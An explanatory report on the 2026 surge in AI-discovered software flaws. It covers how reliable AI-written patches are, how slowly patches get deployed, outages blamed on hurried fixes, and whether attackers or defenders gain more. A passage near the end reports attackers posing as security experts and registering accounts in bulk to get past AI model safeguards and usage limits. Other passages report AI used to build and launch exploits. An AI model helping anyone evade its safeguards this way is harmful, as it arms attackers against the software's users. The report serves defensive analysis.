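The US government's main response is Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes a clearing house that collects findings from government and industry, identifies the critical ones and coordinates fixes. Gold Eagle brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department with open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, but it cannot order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect the information.

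In August, CISA and the Treasury released a Gold Eagle tool to identify duplicate reports and help validate findings (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Both are among the most tedious parts of triage, and a central body could spot duplicates that separate private lists would miss. But the tool can only compare the reports it receives, so researchers who write directly to the kernel's developers bypass it. Some researchers may also hesitate to report unpatched flaws to a group that includes the Defense Department, because of the old dispute over whether US agencies should keep vulnerabilities secret for spying.

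Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. In October, CISA's Chris Butera was still discussing how the programme coordinated bug discovery, according to *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (Federal News Network, 2026). The best measure of its success would be how many duplicate or mistaken reports it keeps away from maintainers and how many repairs it speeds up.

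AI companies also offer help, much of it their own products. Besides free scans, Anthropic gives eligible open-source maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription, and lets security professionals apply for versions of its safeguards that permit more defensive work. These offers may speed up repairs, but the free scans also add to the reports maintainers receive, and none of the offers pays for someone to read them. Stenberg's slides describe open-source projects as understaffed and underfunded, and he notes that companies still like to get their software for free.

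Reports that include a patch help maintainers more directly. According to the October slides, reports to curl rarely contained fixes. Many of Anthropic's November findings came with patches, and some were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. The kernel may be further along. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

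But patches need review too. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, after a steep rise in changes written with AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the code they submit, and curl's policy asks people who report flaws to explain them briefly in their own words. He reported in December that 2026 would set a record for the number of people whose code curl had accepted, and he attributed the increase largely to AI. He welcomed the new contributors, but he was spending more time reviewing their work.

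## Whether fixes work and reach the machines that need them

Maintainers review AI-written patches because a patch can look right and still fail. A careless repair of the photo viewer, for example, would set aside memory for 8,000 characters instead of 64. The researcher's test photograph, with its 5,000-character caption, would no longer crash the program, so the maker might publish the patch and close the report. An attacker could still exploit the flaw with a caption longer than 8,000 characters.

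### How often AI-written patches work

1Password, which makes a password manager, released a large test of such patches at Black Hat on 6 August. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six recently disclosed flaws. One was Copy Fail, which gives an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. The others were in Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Spring AI (a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs) and Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI. The researchers chose recent flaws because the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Repairing each flaw completely required changes in several places.

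Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, 20 for each combination of three set-ups and nine prompts. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the repair, as a mistaken bug report would. The researchers discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had searched for the official patch. The table shows the results for the rest, and its breakdown of failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

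| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to attack | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left a way to attack and added a new flaw | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. The rate was 31% even when the models received only correct guidance, so bad information explains only a little of the shortfall. With wrong guidance, the rate was 15%.

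More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were also fragile. In Spring AI, the flaw lets an attacker's text reach a component that executes it as a command. Both models often filtered out certain characters but left the component in place, so text written differently might still reach it. The proper repair is to replace the component with a restricted one.

The test included thousands of attempts but only six flaws, so its results are precise for those six and much weaker evidence about flaws in general. The researchers chose hard cases, and success varied widely among them. They also kept the tools' default settings and limited the cost, and 1Password acknowledges criticism that these choices may have held the models back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports that the test left out stronger models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

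A team at Georgia Tech got much better results with older models. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of models and coding tools on 63 flaws that the organisers of a US government competition had planted in 24 open-source projects. For each flaw, the agent received the crash record and an input that crashed the program. It had up to three attempts and saw the error messages after a failed one. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). An AI agent from 2025 had repaired 33 (52%) of the same flaws.

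Since the models in the 1Password test were newer, the difference probably comes from the tasks. The flaws Team Atlanta's agents worked on were meant to be varied rather than especially hard to repair, and the agents had accurate information and could learn from failed tests. The two results are compatible if AI can repair most ordinary flaws but few complicated ones.

Both teams found many patches that passed tests but were wrong. Team Atlanta checked all 630 patches by hand and found that, even with the best combination, about a fifth of those that had passed every automatic check were incorrect. Some enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the miscalculation that overfilled it, like the careless repair of the photo viewer. Tests can also reject valid repairs, as five did in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (giovannigatti, 2026), a comparison of five models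 on 20 real flaws. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by three to seven percentage points.

An average attempt in the 1Password test cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If one in four succeeds, a clean patch costs around ten dollars, not counting the work of identifying it among the four. Anthropic advised 1Password to judge patches by running the program rather than by reading the code, and to leave the final review to human experts. As a cheap partial remedy, Team Atlanta had several agents write patches for the same flaw and asked another model to choose among them. This nearly always worked better than relying on the best single agent, and three candidates were enough.

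Skipping the checks could cancel out the benefit of faster patching. In the earlier example, a team made 300 fixes a year and 30 were faulty, so it removed 270 flaws on balance. If it used AI to produce 600 patches a year and released them all unchecked, it would remove about 263 flaws on balance, at the failure rates 1Password found. It would also mark more than 300 flaws as fixed when the program was no safer, and change the program's behaviour in about 120 other cases.

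### From a published patch to a protected machine

A correct patch protects a computer only once it is installed. An organisation has to notice the patch, find out which of its computers run the program, test the new version, choose a time when people can do without the system, install the update and check that everything still works.

The University of Idaho's *Oracle Critical Patch Updates*, a notice from its IT staff, gives the schedule for a database update that became available on 8 May 2026. The staff planned to install it on test systems on 12 May and on the live systems at 11 pm on 29 May, and expected an outage of one to three hours. Beforehand they had to submit a change request, coordinate with an outside supplier and announce the outage. Under this plan, the live systems would run for three weeks with flaws that Oracle had already made public, even though nobody was careless or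 especially slow.

Browsers skip most of these steps. A browser downloads its own updates and installs them when the user restarts it, and few other programs depend on its exact version. Schneier writes in a post collected under *Entries Tagged "patching"* that the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox "will never again be available to attackers". That is nearly true for a program that updates itself, though some people never restart their browser and some companies turn off automatic updates.

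Cloud services also get fixes quickly, because the company that runs a service can patch it once for every customer. Help Net Security's *Oracle rolls out monthly security patch updates* notes that Oracle continuously updates the services it manages, whereas customers who run its software themselves have to install the patches.

Software makers can sometimes force an update on machines they don't run. In July, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in WordPress that let attackers take over sites in their default configuration. Because the flaw was so serious, WordPress's developers pushed the fix to affected sites through the automatic update system, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The fix came out on a Friday, and SANS told site owners who installed it on Monday or later to assume that someone had already broken in.

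Few factories or hospitals could have moved that fast. A controller on a production line may run day and night, so updating it means stopping the line. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before changing a scanner's software, and a failed update can mean cancelled appointments. These are good reasons to wait, but the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that many ransomware groups scan the internet for organisations that have put off an update.

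### How long organisations take

The largest recent measurements concern flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organisations should fix these first. Verizon, the US telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations for its yearly report on data breaches, which CyberScoop summarises in *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the report, published further figures in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

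| Flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws a typical organisation had to patch (median) | 11 | 16 |
| Share that organisations fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of affected installations still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

Multiplying the first two rows suggests that a typical organisation fully patched about four of these flaws in both years (38% of 11, then 26% of 16). This estimate is crude because it combines a median with an overall share, but it fits what Qualys saw. Abbasi says organisations closed more individual cases in 2025 than ever before but still fell behind, because the number of cases rose by 78% in a year.

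Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge, as Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* also points out. Organisations were losing ground before Mythos existed. They had far more to patch by November 2026, when Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to Qualys figures in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

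Other measurements give very different times. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws, while Qualys reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. Such figures depend heavily on when timing starts and what counts as finished. An organisation with 1,000 affected computers might patch 900 in the first week and the last one in the tenth. The typical computer would be patched within days, but the organisation would take more than two months to finish. A median that covers only closed cases also leaves out the machines nobody ever patches.

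Governments want flaws dealt with much faster. SANS reports that on Tuesday 7 July, CISA added four flaws to its list and expected US civilian agencies to deal with them by Friday. One was a maximum-severity flaw in ColdFusion, an Adobe product for building websites. Adobe had published a fix for that flaw a week earlier.

### Who benefits when most organisations patch slowly

Tom Uren argues from these delays, in *Ransomware Uses AI To Amp Up Negotiations*, that the surge will help only a few. He accepts that AI is clearing out decades of insecure code and that the big software makers are publishing the fixes. But he writes that many organisations will never install them, and that AI makes it easier for attackers to turn a patch into an exploit. He thinks cloud services and the minority of organisations that patch diligently may become safer, while the majority end up less secure than before.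 In the accompanying Risky Bulletin podcast of the same title (2026), he says that the flood of patches is "creating more and more unpatched vulnerabilities".

A patch publicizes a flaw that already existed. This publicity does less harm if attackers' own AI would have found the flaw anyway.

Uren also doesn't say how large his majority is. The Qualys data suggest that few machines stay unpatched for good, at least among organisations that pay for a service to track their flaws. In 2025, these organisations showed no sign of closing about 9% of cases. That is still some 47 million, and an attacker may need only one forgotten server to get into a company. Organisations without such a service probably do worse.

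An organisation that *never* patches may not lose much from the surge, because attackers can already choose among years of published flaws in its systems. One that patches slowly but steadily has more to lose. The number of known flaws open on its machines at any moment is roughly

*new patches per week × weeks of delay*

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example takes seven weeks to install each patch. If two patches a week affect its systems, about 14 known flaws are unpatched at any time. If AI discovery raises that to ten patches a week, about 70 are unpatched, even though each patch still takes seven weeks. To get back to 14, the IT department would have to install every patch within ten days.

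This makes Uren's warning plausible for many organisations, but it isn't a reason to withhold patches. Uren says on the podcast that he sees no alternative to patching.

Software makers have responded by releasing fixes more often. Oracle began issuing monthly updates for critical flaws only on 28 May 2026, and it continues to issue larger quarterly updates. Adobe began releasing fixes twice a month on 14 July. Adobe says it made the change because the number of flaws is growing and attackers now begin exploiting published flaws within hours instead of days.

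A finished fix waits, on average, half the interval between releases. Oracle's change therefore cuts the average wait for a critical fix from about six and a half weeks to about two, and Adobe's cuts it from about two weeks to one. Every customer benefits, because everyone's machines remain vulnerable during the wait.

But the new schedules shorten only the time before a patch is published, while Uren's argument is about the time afterwards, when attackers can study a patch that customers have not yet installed. Oracle's monthly updates are smaller than the quarterly ones, so customers may be able to test them faster. If the University of Idaho installed every one in the same way, though, it would go through the change request, the test and the night-time outage twelve times a year instead of four.

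Automatic updates answer Uren better, since they work for organisations that would otherwise do nothing. They also take away the customer's chance to test.

### Patching without testing and the outages of November 2026

Anscombe described this dilemma in WeLiveSecurity as a choice between unpatched and untested software. The case for testing is stronger if a fifth of AI-written fixes change how the program behaves, as they did in the 1Password study.

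A series of technology failures in November 2026 seemed to result from organisations hurrying. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations for them in an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| November 2026 | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer |
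| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its internal hardware systems |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | National Security Agency | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency |

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the National Security Agency (NSA), did "not come back up" after being patched for serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. AI had recently helped to find the flaws, and an alert in October had urged everyone to update. Clayton's account is more specific than the agency's but compatible with it, since installing patches is a form of maintenance. This is the clearest case of the surge in discoveries leading to an outage, although it rests on one official's remark in a television interview.

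The evidence for the others is weaker. Updates went wrong at Microsoft and Apple, but Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for, and Apple's update may have been unrelated to security. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed hurried repairs of AI-found flaws. Security specialists told The Straits Times that rapid patching was probably a major factor, though the report describes the causes as still unclear. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

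The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies agreed. Hurried patching could still have played a part, because several organisations could each break their own systems independently. But large organisations had outages before AI found many flaws, and nobody has shown that November had more patch-related failures than usual. Urgent patching probably caused at least one serious outage, but its part in the rest is unknown.

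Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if staff are not careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But a team could rush only the patches for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and test the others at its usual pace. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Straits Times that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or 1.4%.

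But the team often learns which flaws belong to the 1.4% only after the attacks have begun. It can make a reasonable guess by checking whether strangers can reach the affected machine over the internet. It can also install a patch on a few unimportant computers first and continue the next day if nothing breaks. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, suggests that AI could eventually test updates on a simulated copy of an organisation's systems. If that worked, it would ease the dilemma far more than another change in release schedules, because testing is what slows careful organisations down.

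### Machines that will never get a patch

AI may find flaws in a product whose maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, but the maker will never publish a fix. According to SQ Magazine, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that patching alone won't always be enough for unsupported technology and that organisations may have to replace it. Replacing a laptop is easy, but an old controller may be part of a machine that the factory expected to use for another fifteen years.

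SANS reports that the NCSC has warned of increased attacks on the computer systems that run industrial equipment in several sectors worldwide. At Black Hat, these systems and other connected devices got far less attention than AI, according to Forrester's analysts.

Owners can still make an unpatched machine harder for attackers to reach. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argues in Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that telling people to patch faster will have limited effect, and that organisations need to expose fewer systems to the internet. An old controller on an isolated network still has its flaws, but an attacker has to get into that network before exploiting them.

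The officials on the Black Hat panel were considering these older weaknesses as well as the new discoveries. Jonathon Ellison, the NCSC's director of national resilience, blamed the backlog of unrepaired flaws on years of "underinvestment" in cybersecurity, according to E&E News. He expected AI to greatly improve threat detection eventually, but only after "a really, really rocky road". Software that updates itself could catch up within the few difficult years that the officials expected. Much industrial equipment will stay in use longer than that, and Clayton told a congressional committee in November that old systems were ageing much faster as computers became more capable.

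## Whether attackers gain more than defenders

A slow patch does harm only if someone exploits the flaw before users install the patch. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument, that fixes reach users before attackers profit from the flaws, therefore depends on the speed of both attackers and defenders. AI can help both, and the researcher who examined the photo viewer could have used the same model as the criminal who emailed the booby-trapped photograph.

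### Weston's argument about scarcity

David Weston made the best-known case that attackers stand to gain more in his Black Hat keynote, "The End of Rare". He started with security boundaries, the barriers that separate one part of a computer system from another. A login system, for example, keeps strangers out of an account, and a sandbox stops an attacker who takes over a program such as a browser from reaching the rest of the machine. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) quotes him as saying that every control in a company "relies on these not being easy to undermine".

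For decades, experts took a long time to find flaws in security boundaries, so most criminals went around those boundaries, for instance by tricking an employee into revealing a password. It was enough for defenders to patch the occasional serious flaw and watch for intruders.

AI makes such flaws easier to find and exploit. Weston said Microsoft was seeing nine times the vulnerability volume it had seen in March, which at a steady growth rate would mean a doubling about every six weeks. Plaskett (2026), in *Postcards From Las Vegas*, recalls Weston describing a nearly exponential rise in the cases people report to Microsoft's security response centre. The ninefold figure may therefore count reports, some of which are duplicates or mistakes. Microsoft's monthly batches of fixes grew less than fourfold between April and July.

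The keynote also gave a figure for the cost of exploitation. According to Black Kite, a company that assesses the security of its customers' suppliers, AI produced working demonstrations for 182 of roughly 200 Linux kernel flaws, at an average of $3.61 and 21.5 minutes each. OpenAI's October search of the kernel cost $1,279 per flaw, but its system had to find the flaws and then gain full control of the machine. This rough comparison suggests that finding a flaw can cost far more than exploiting one that somebody else has found.

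Weston concluded that defenders will lose if they keep patching flaws and finding ways to detect exploits one at a time. Attackers can produce the next exploit cheaply, while policies, audits and budgets slow defenders down. He wants software makers to use AI to build programs with fewer flaws.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to make a similar argument. In the model, finding more flaws helps only while organisations can repair them as fast as they are found.

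Weston's conclusion depends on whether flaws in the boundaries are sparse or dense, the question Geer raised in 2014. Patching them one at a time works much better if they are sparse. Weston said of the rise since March, "We don't know if this curve is going to hold true." That rise was in discoveries, which do not necessarily lead to more attacks.

### How much attacks have increased

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the two. It covers January 2025 to August 2026, including the doubling of monthly disclosures mentioned earlier. The table combines the study's attack figures as reported by Markovic and by Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

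| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Total that Google rated High Risk | 28 | 75 |

Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Dividing the 127 exploited flaws of 2025 by that year's 48,175 CVEs gives a similar share, 0.26%, so by this measure the number of exploited flaws grew nearly as fast as the number disclosed. Many of the 2026 flaws were only weeks old when the study ended, and attackers may still exploit some of them.

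High Risk flaws account for the entire increase in attacks. Google gives a flaw this rating if attackers can exploit it reliably and on a wide scale, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacle, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report on the study. The monthly average for these flaws quadrupled, from 2.3 to 9.4, while the average for all other flaws was 8.25 in both periods.

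Most of the growth came from n-days. Subtracting the zero-days leaves two or three n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements because this is easier than finding new flaws. The low cost of the kernel demonstrations in Weston's keynote supports that explanation, though the count doesn't show which tools attackers used.

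Zero-days rose too, averaging 11 a month, or about 88 by the end of August. That is almost as many as the 90 that *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted for all of 2025. The record for a full year was 100, in 2023. But August alone had 22, and the other seven months averaged between nine and ten. One bad month is not enough to show that attackers have begun finding many more flaws of their own.

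VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 are more encouraging. The number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10% from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, concluded that the danger from AI discovery had been real but modest.

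The two studies count different things. VulnCheck lists 495 exploited flaws in six months, a third of them in software for managing websites, while Google lists 141 in eight months. VulnCheck's data also end in June, soon after Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April and Microsoft and OpenAI launched their systems in May, as The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) points out. Google's count includes the two months after June, when disclosures were highest.

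Neither percentage is a good measure of total harm. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because part of the growth in published flaws came from more organisations gaining the right to assign CVE numbers. Both studies also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw used against 10,000 companies counts the same as a flaw used against one.

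### Attacks on flaws that AI found

Google also found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run instructions on somebody else's machine over a network.

| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher (the remainder) | about 3% | about 3% |

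AI-found flaws therefore differ from others mostly in the shares rated low and medium risk. They were no more likely than others to fall into the higher classes, where the growth in attacks occurred. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers using AI to examine important infrastructure rather than obscure programs. The comparison also misses AI-found flaws whose records do not mention AI.

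VulnCheck found no sign that attackers prefer AI-found flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws VulnCheck could identify, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. But if AI doubles the number of flaws found and attackers keep exploiting the same share, they will exploit twice as many.

One of the 14 was in BeyondTrust software that technicians use to control other people's computers remotely. An AI research agent from Hacktron found the flaw, which let a stranger run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure in February 2026, and five more groups followed within a week. They stole data and installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines.

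A defender's AI found the BeyondTrust flaw, and attacks followed the announcement before a typical organisation would have finished patching. The speed alone doesn't show that the attackers used AI, since criminals began exploiting Log4j within hours of its disclosure in 2021. No one knows whether any of the six groups would have found the BeyondTrust flaw independently. Google calls attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

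Attackers also use AI to find flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. They planned to use it against many targets at once. Google's warning to the software's maker may have prevented the attack. The evidence for AI's role is indirect but fairly good. The exploit's code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which a criminal would have little reason to write by hand.

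The same report describes a North Korean group that sent an AI model thousands of prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and its incident-response company Mandiant had found attackers using an AI system that exploited patched flaws without human input. These cases make Google's explanation for the growth in n-days more plausible, though they don't show how many attacks involve AI.

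### How often attackers would find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used it. Suppose a software maker fixes 100 flaws, and attackers would have found 20 of them. The other 80 fixes prevented no attacks, and publishing them showed attackers where to look on unpatched machines. Much of the dispute over who gains from AI therefore depends on **rediscovery**, which is when two parties independently find the same flaw.

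Two studies in 2017 estimated how often a second party finds the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws behind such exploits within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined duplicate reports in the records of several large projects, including browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second finder within a year. The rate for Android alone was 22%, according to a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates disclosure.

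The results differ partly because people who collect exploits favour flaws that others are unlikely to find, while public projects also receive reports of easy flaws. RAND's method also missed anyone who found a flaw and didn't disclose it. Both studies measured searches by people and older tools, so they are a historical baseline rather than an estimate for 2026.

Duplicates now seem to be more common. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported in an April mailing-list discussion that several groups using AI were finding the same flaws before the embargo on them had ended. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, added that the kernel's developers were getting duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix. Torvalds concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware.

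In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. This is the closest thing to a rate. It is one developer's impression of one project, but it is well above the range from 2017.

The effect on disclosure can be worked out from Rescorla's rule, which compares the harm attackers do after a flaw becomes public with the harm they would do in secret. Rearranged, it gives a limit on public harm for each chance of rediscovery:

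*public harm < private harm × p / (1 − p)*

| Chance that an attacker would find the flaw | Publishing helps if public harm is less than |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | about one-sixteenth of private harm |
| 20% (top of the range in *Taking Stock*) | one-quarter of private harm |
| 33% (Samba) | half of private harm |

More rediscovery therefore strengthens the case for finding and publishing flaws, especially in a browser whose updates arrive before most attackers can act. It strengthens the case less for the hospital, where public harm may exceed private harm. If it does, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 50% for finding and publishing flaws to be worthwhile. These rates also measure rediscovery by people who report flaws, and attackers may search different programs or look for different mistakes. Bagnall noted that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, which raises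 public harm.

### Which models find the same flaws

Duplicate reports exaggerate the overlap if they mostly concern easy flaws. David and Gervais (2026) tested harder ones in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three other models the files containing six flaws that Mythos had apparently found, including the old one in OpenBSD. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts and Claude Opus in 1. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, found it in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. Usually a model settled on other suspicious code in the same file and missed the real flaw.

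The models got a great deal of help because the test chose the file for them, but they had only 15 minutes for each stage. The version names for Claude and Kimi also date from 2025, so an attacker with a newer model and more time would probably do better. Even so, the results suggest that not everybody with a chatbot will immediately find whatever the strongest model finds.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents that review code. Nearly all of them caught the easy flaws, but the weaker four found at most one in five of the contested ones. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, and missed only four that the predecessor had found. All eight agents missed the same 23 flaws, far more than one would expect if their mistakes were independent.

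Models also overlap in the targets they can exploit. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark that Weston cited in his keynote, Mythos and GPT-5.5 each succeeded on some targets where the other failed. All the other models together exploited 61 targets, and the two leaders between them also exploited 57 of those.

If attackers' models behave the same way, having the stronger model matters more than having more searchers. A defender who searches first with the better model can remove nearly all the flaws an attacker with an older model would find. If the attacker gets the better model first, the defender's earlier search gives little protection against flaws only the new model can find.

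### The defenders' advantages and their limits

Software makers can search their own code before anyone else sees it. An attacker who has only the finished program must first work out what its code does, which takes longer. The Next Web reports that Google's staff found most of the vulnerabilities fixed in a recent Chrome update. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026, up from 309 in July 2025.

This advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the same code as its maintainers. Attackers may also steal private code. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies linked to China broke into technology companies and may have taken source code, which could help them find zero-days in those companies' products. AI also makes finished programs easier to analyse, according to Google's May report.

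Defenders' second advantage is early access to the strongest models, through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak. Garrity expects this access to help defenders strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws first. Other models did poorly on the flaws that Mythos found, which supports his view because it suggests that defenders had a head start.

But a head start is useful only if software makers fix the flaws before it ends. By late November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. AI companies also cannot reserve their models entirely for defenders. Google found attackers registering accounts in bulk to get around usage limits and posing as security experts to get past safeguards.

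Access to open-weight models is harder to limit, because their makers cannot withdraw it from someone who has downloaded them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (October 2026) tested models on five pieces of software with flaws whose details were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Each model tried to exploit the flaws and to repair them. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success.

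| Model | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

On these tasks, the two open-weight models were nearly as good at attacking as Claude Opus 5 and far better than some other closed models. The sample is small, and the researchers chose software they knew well. The tasks also began with a known flaw, so the results are better evidence about exploiting n-days than about finding zero-days. Restricting the strongest models may not hold attackers back much, at least for n-days.

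The study's results were mixed on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Repair scores were higher than attack scores for two of the five pieces of software and lower for the other three. Repair is a stricter task because a patch has to stop the attack and keep the program working. On a separate set of 209 public flaws, GPT-5.5 improved on the older GPT-5.3-Codex mainly at attacking. It demonstrated 201 flaws, up from 161, and repaired 178, up from 175.

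Defenders can fix a flaw for everyone at once if the software updates itself or runs in the cloud, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. A cloud company can repair its service before it tells anyone about the flaw, which leaves attackers no patch to study.

When customers update software themselves, an exploit can reach as many of them as a patch can. The attackers who used the BeyondTrust flaw could try it on any customer who had not yet installed the fix. Francis deSouza, a senior executive at Google Cloud, expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition "a critical window of risk" in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026).

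The patch also has to withstand attackers who study it. Heldt and colleagues let AI agents attack software again after a defending agent had blocked the first exploit. In 92 of 524 such tests, or about one in six, another exploit worked. Some of those tests took place while the defender was still working, so the rate for finished patches may be lower. Software makers have good reason to run the same kind of second attack before releasing a patch, because attackers can run it afterwards.

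## Whether new software will contain fewer flaws

Software makers can test new code before release in the same ways they test patches. The fourth premise of Anscombe's WeLiveSecurity article is that development teams will use AI for this testing. If they do it well, new code will add few flaws, and repairs can eventually catch up with the existing ones. Otherwise, makers will keep releasing new flaws while they repair old ones.

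### Checking code before release

Suppose a programmer adds a slideshow to the photo viewer. Before her change joins the main program, a colleague reviews it, and a server builds the new version and runs a set of tests. During review, an AI model can read the changed lines and the code they depend on, and comment on anything suspicious. During testing, it can try to make a photograph that crashes the new version, and the server can block the change if the model succeeds. A flaw caught at this stage doesn't need a CVE, and the hospital has no patch to install.

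ISRG, the non-profit that issues free website encryption certificates through Let's Encrypt, recommends in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that projects use AI to search all their existing code and then to review every new change. According to *rust-in-peace* (2026), Sergei G's report on his own AI-assisted search of open-source projects, a basic AI check costs a few dollars and takes an evening.

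The eight AI review agents in the test described earlier missed many of the same flaws. If one model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, the review may well miss mistakes in the code. Such a review is still useful against attackers who have only the same model.

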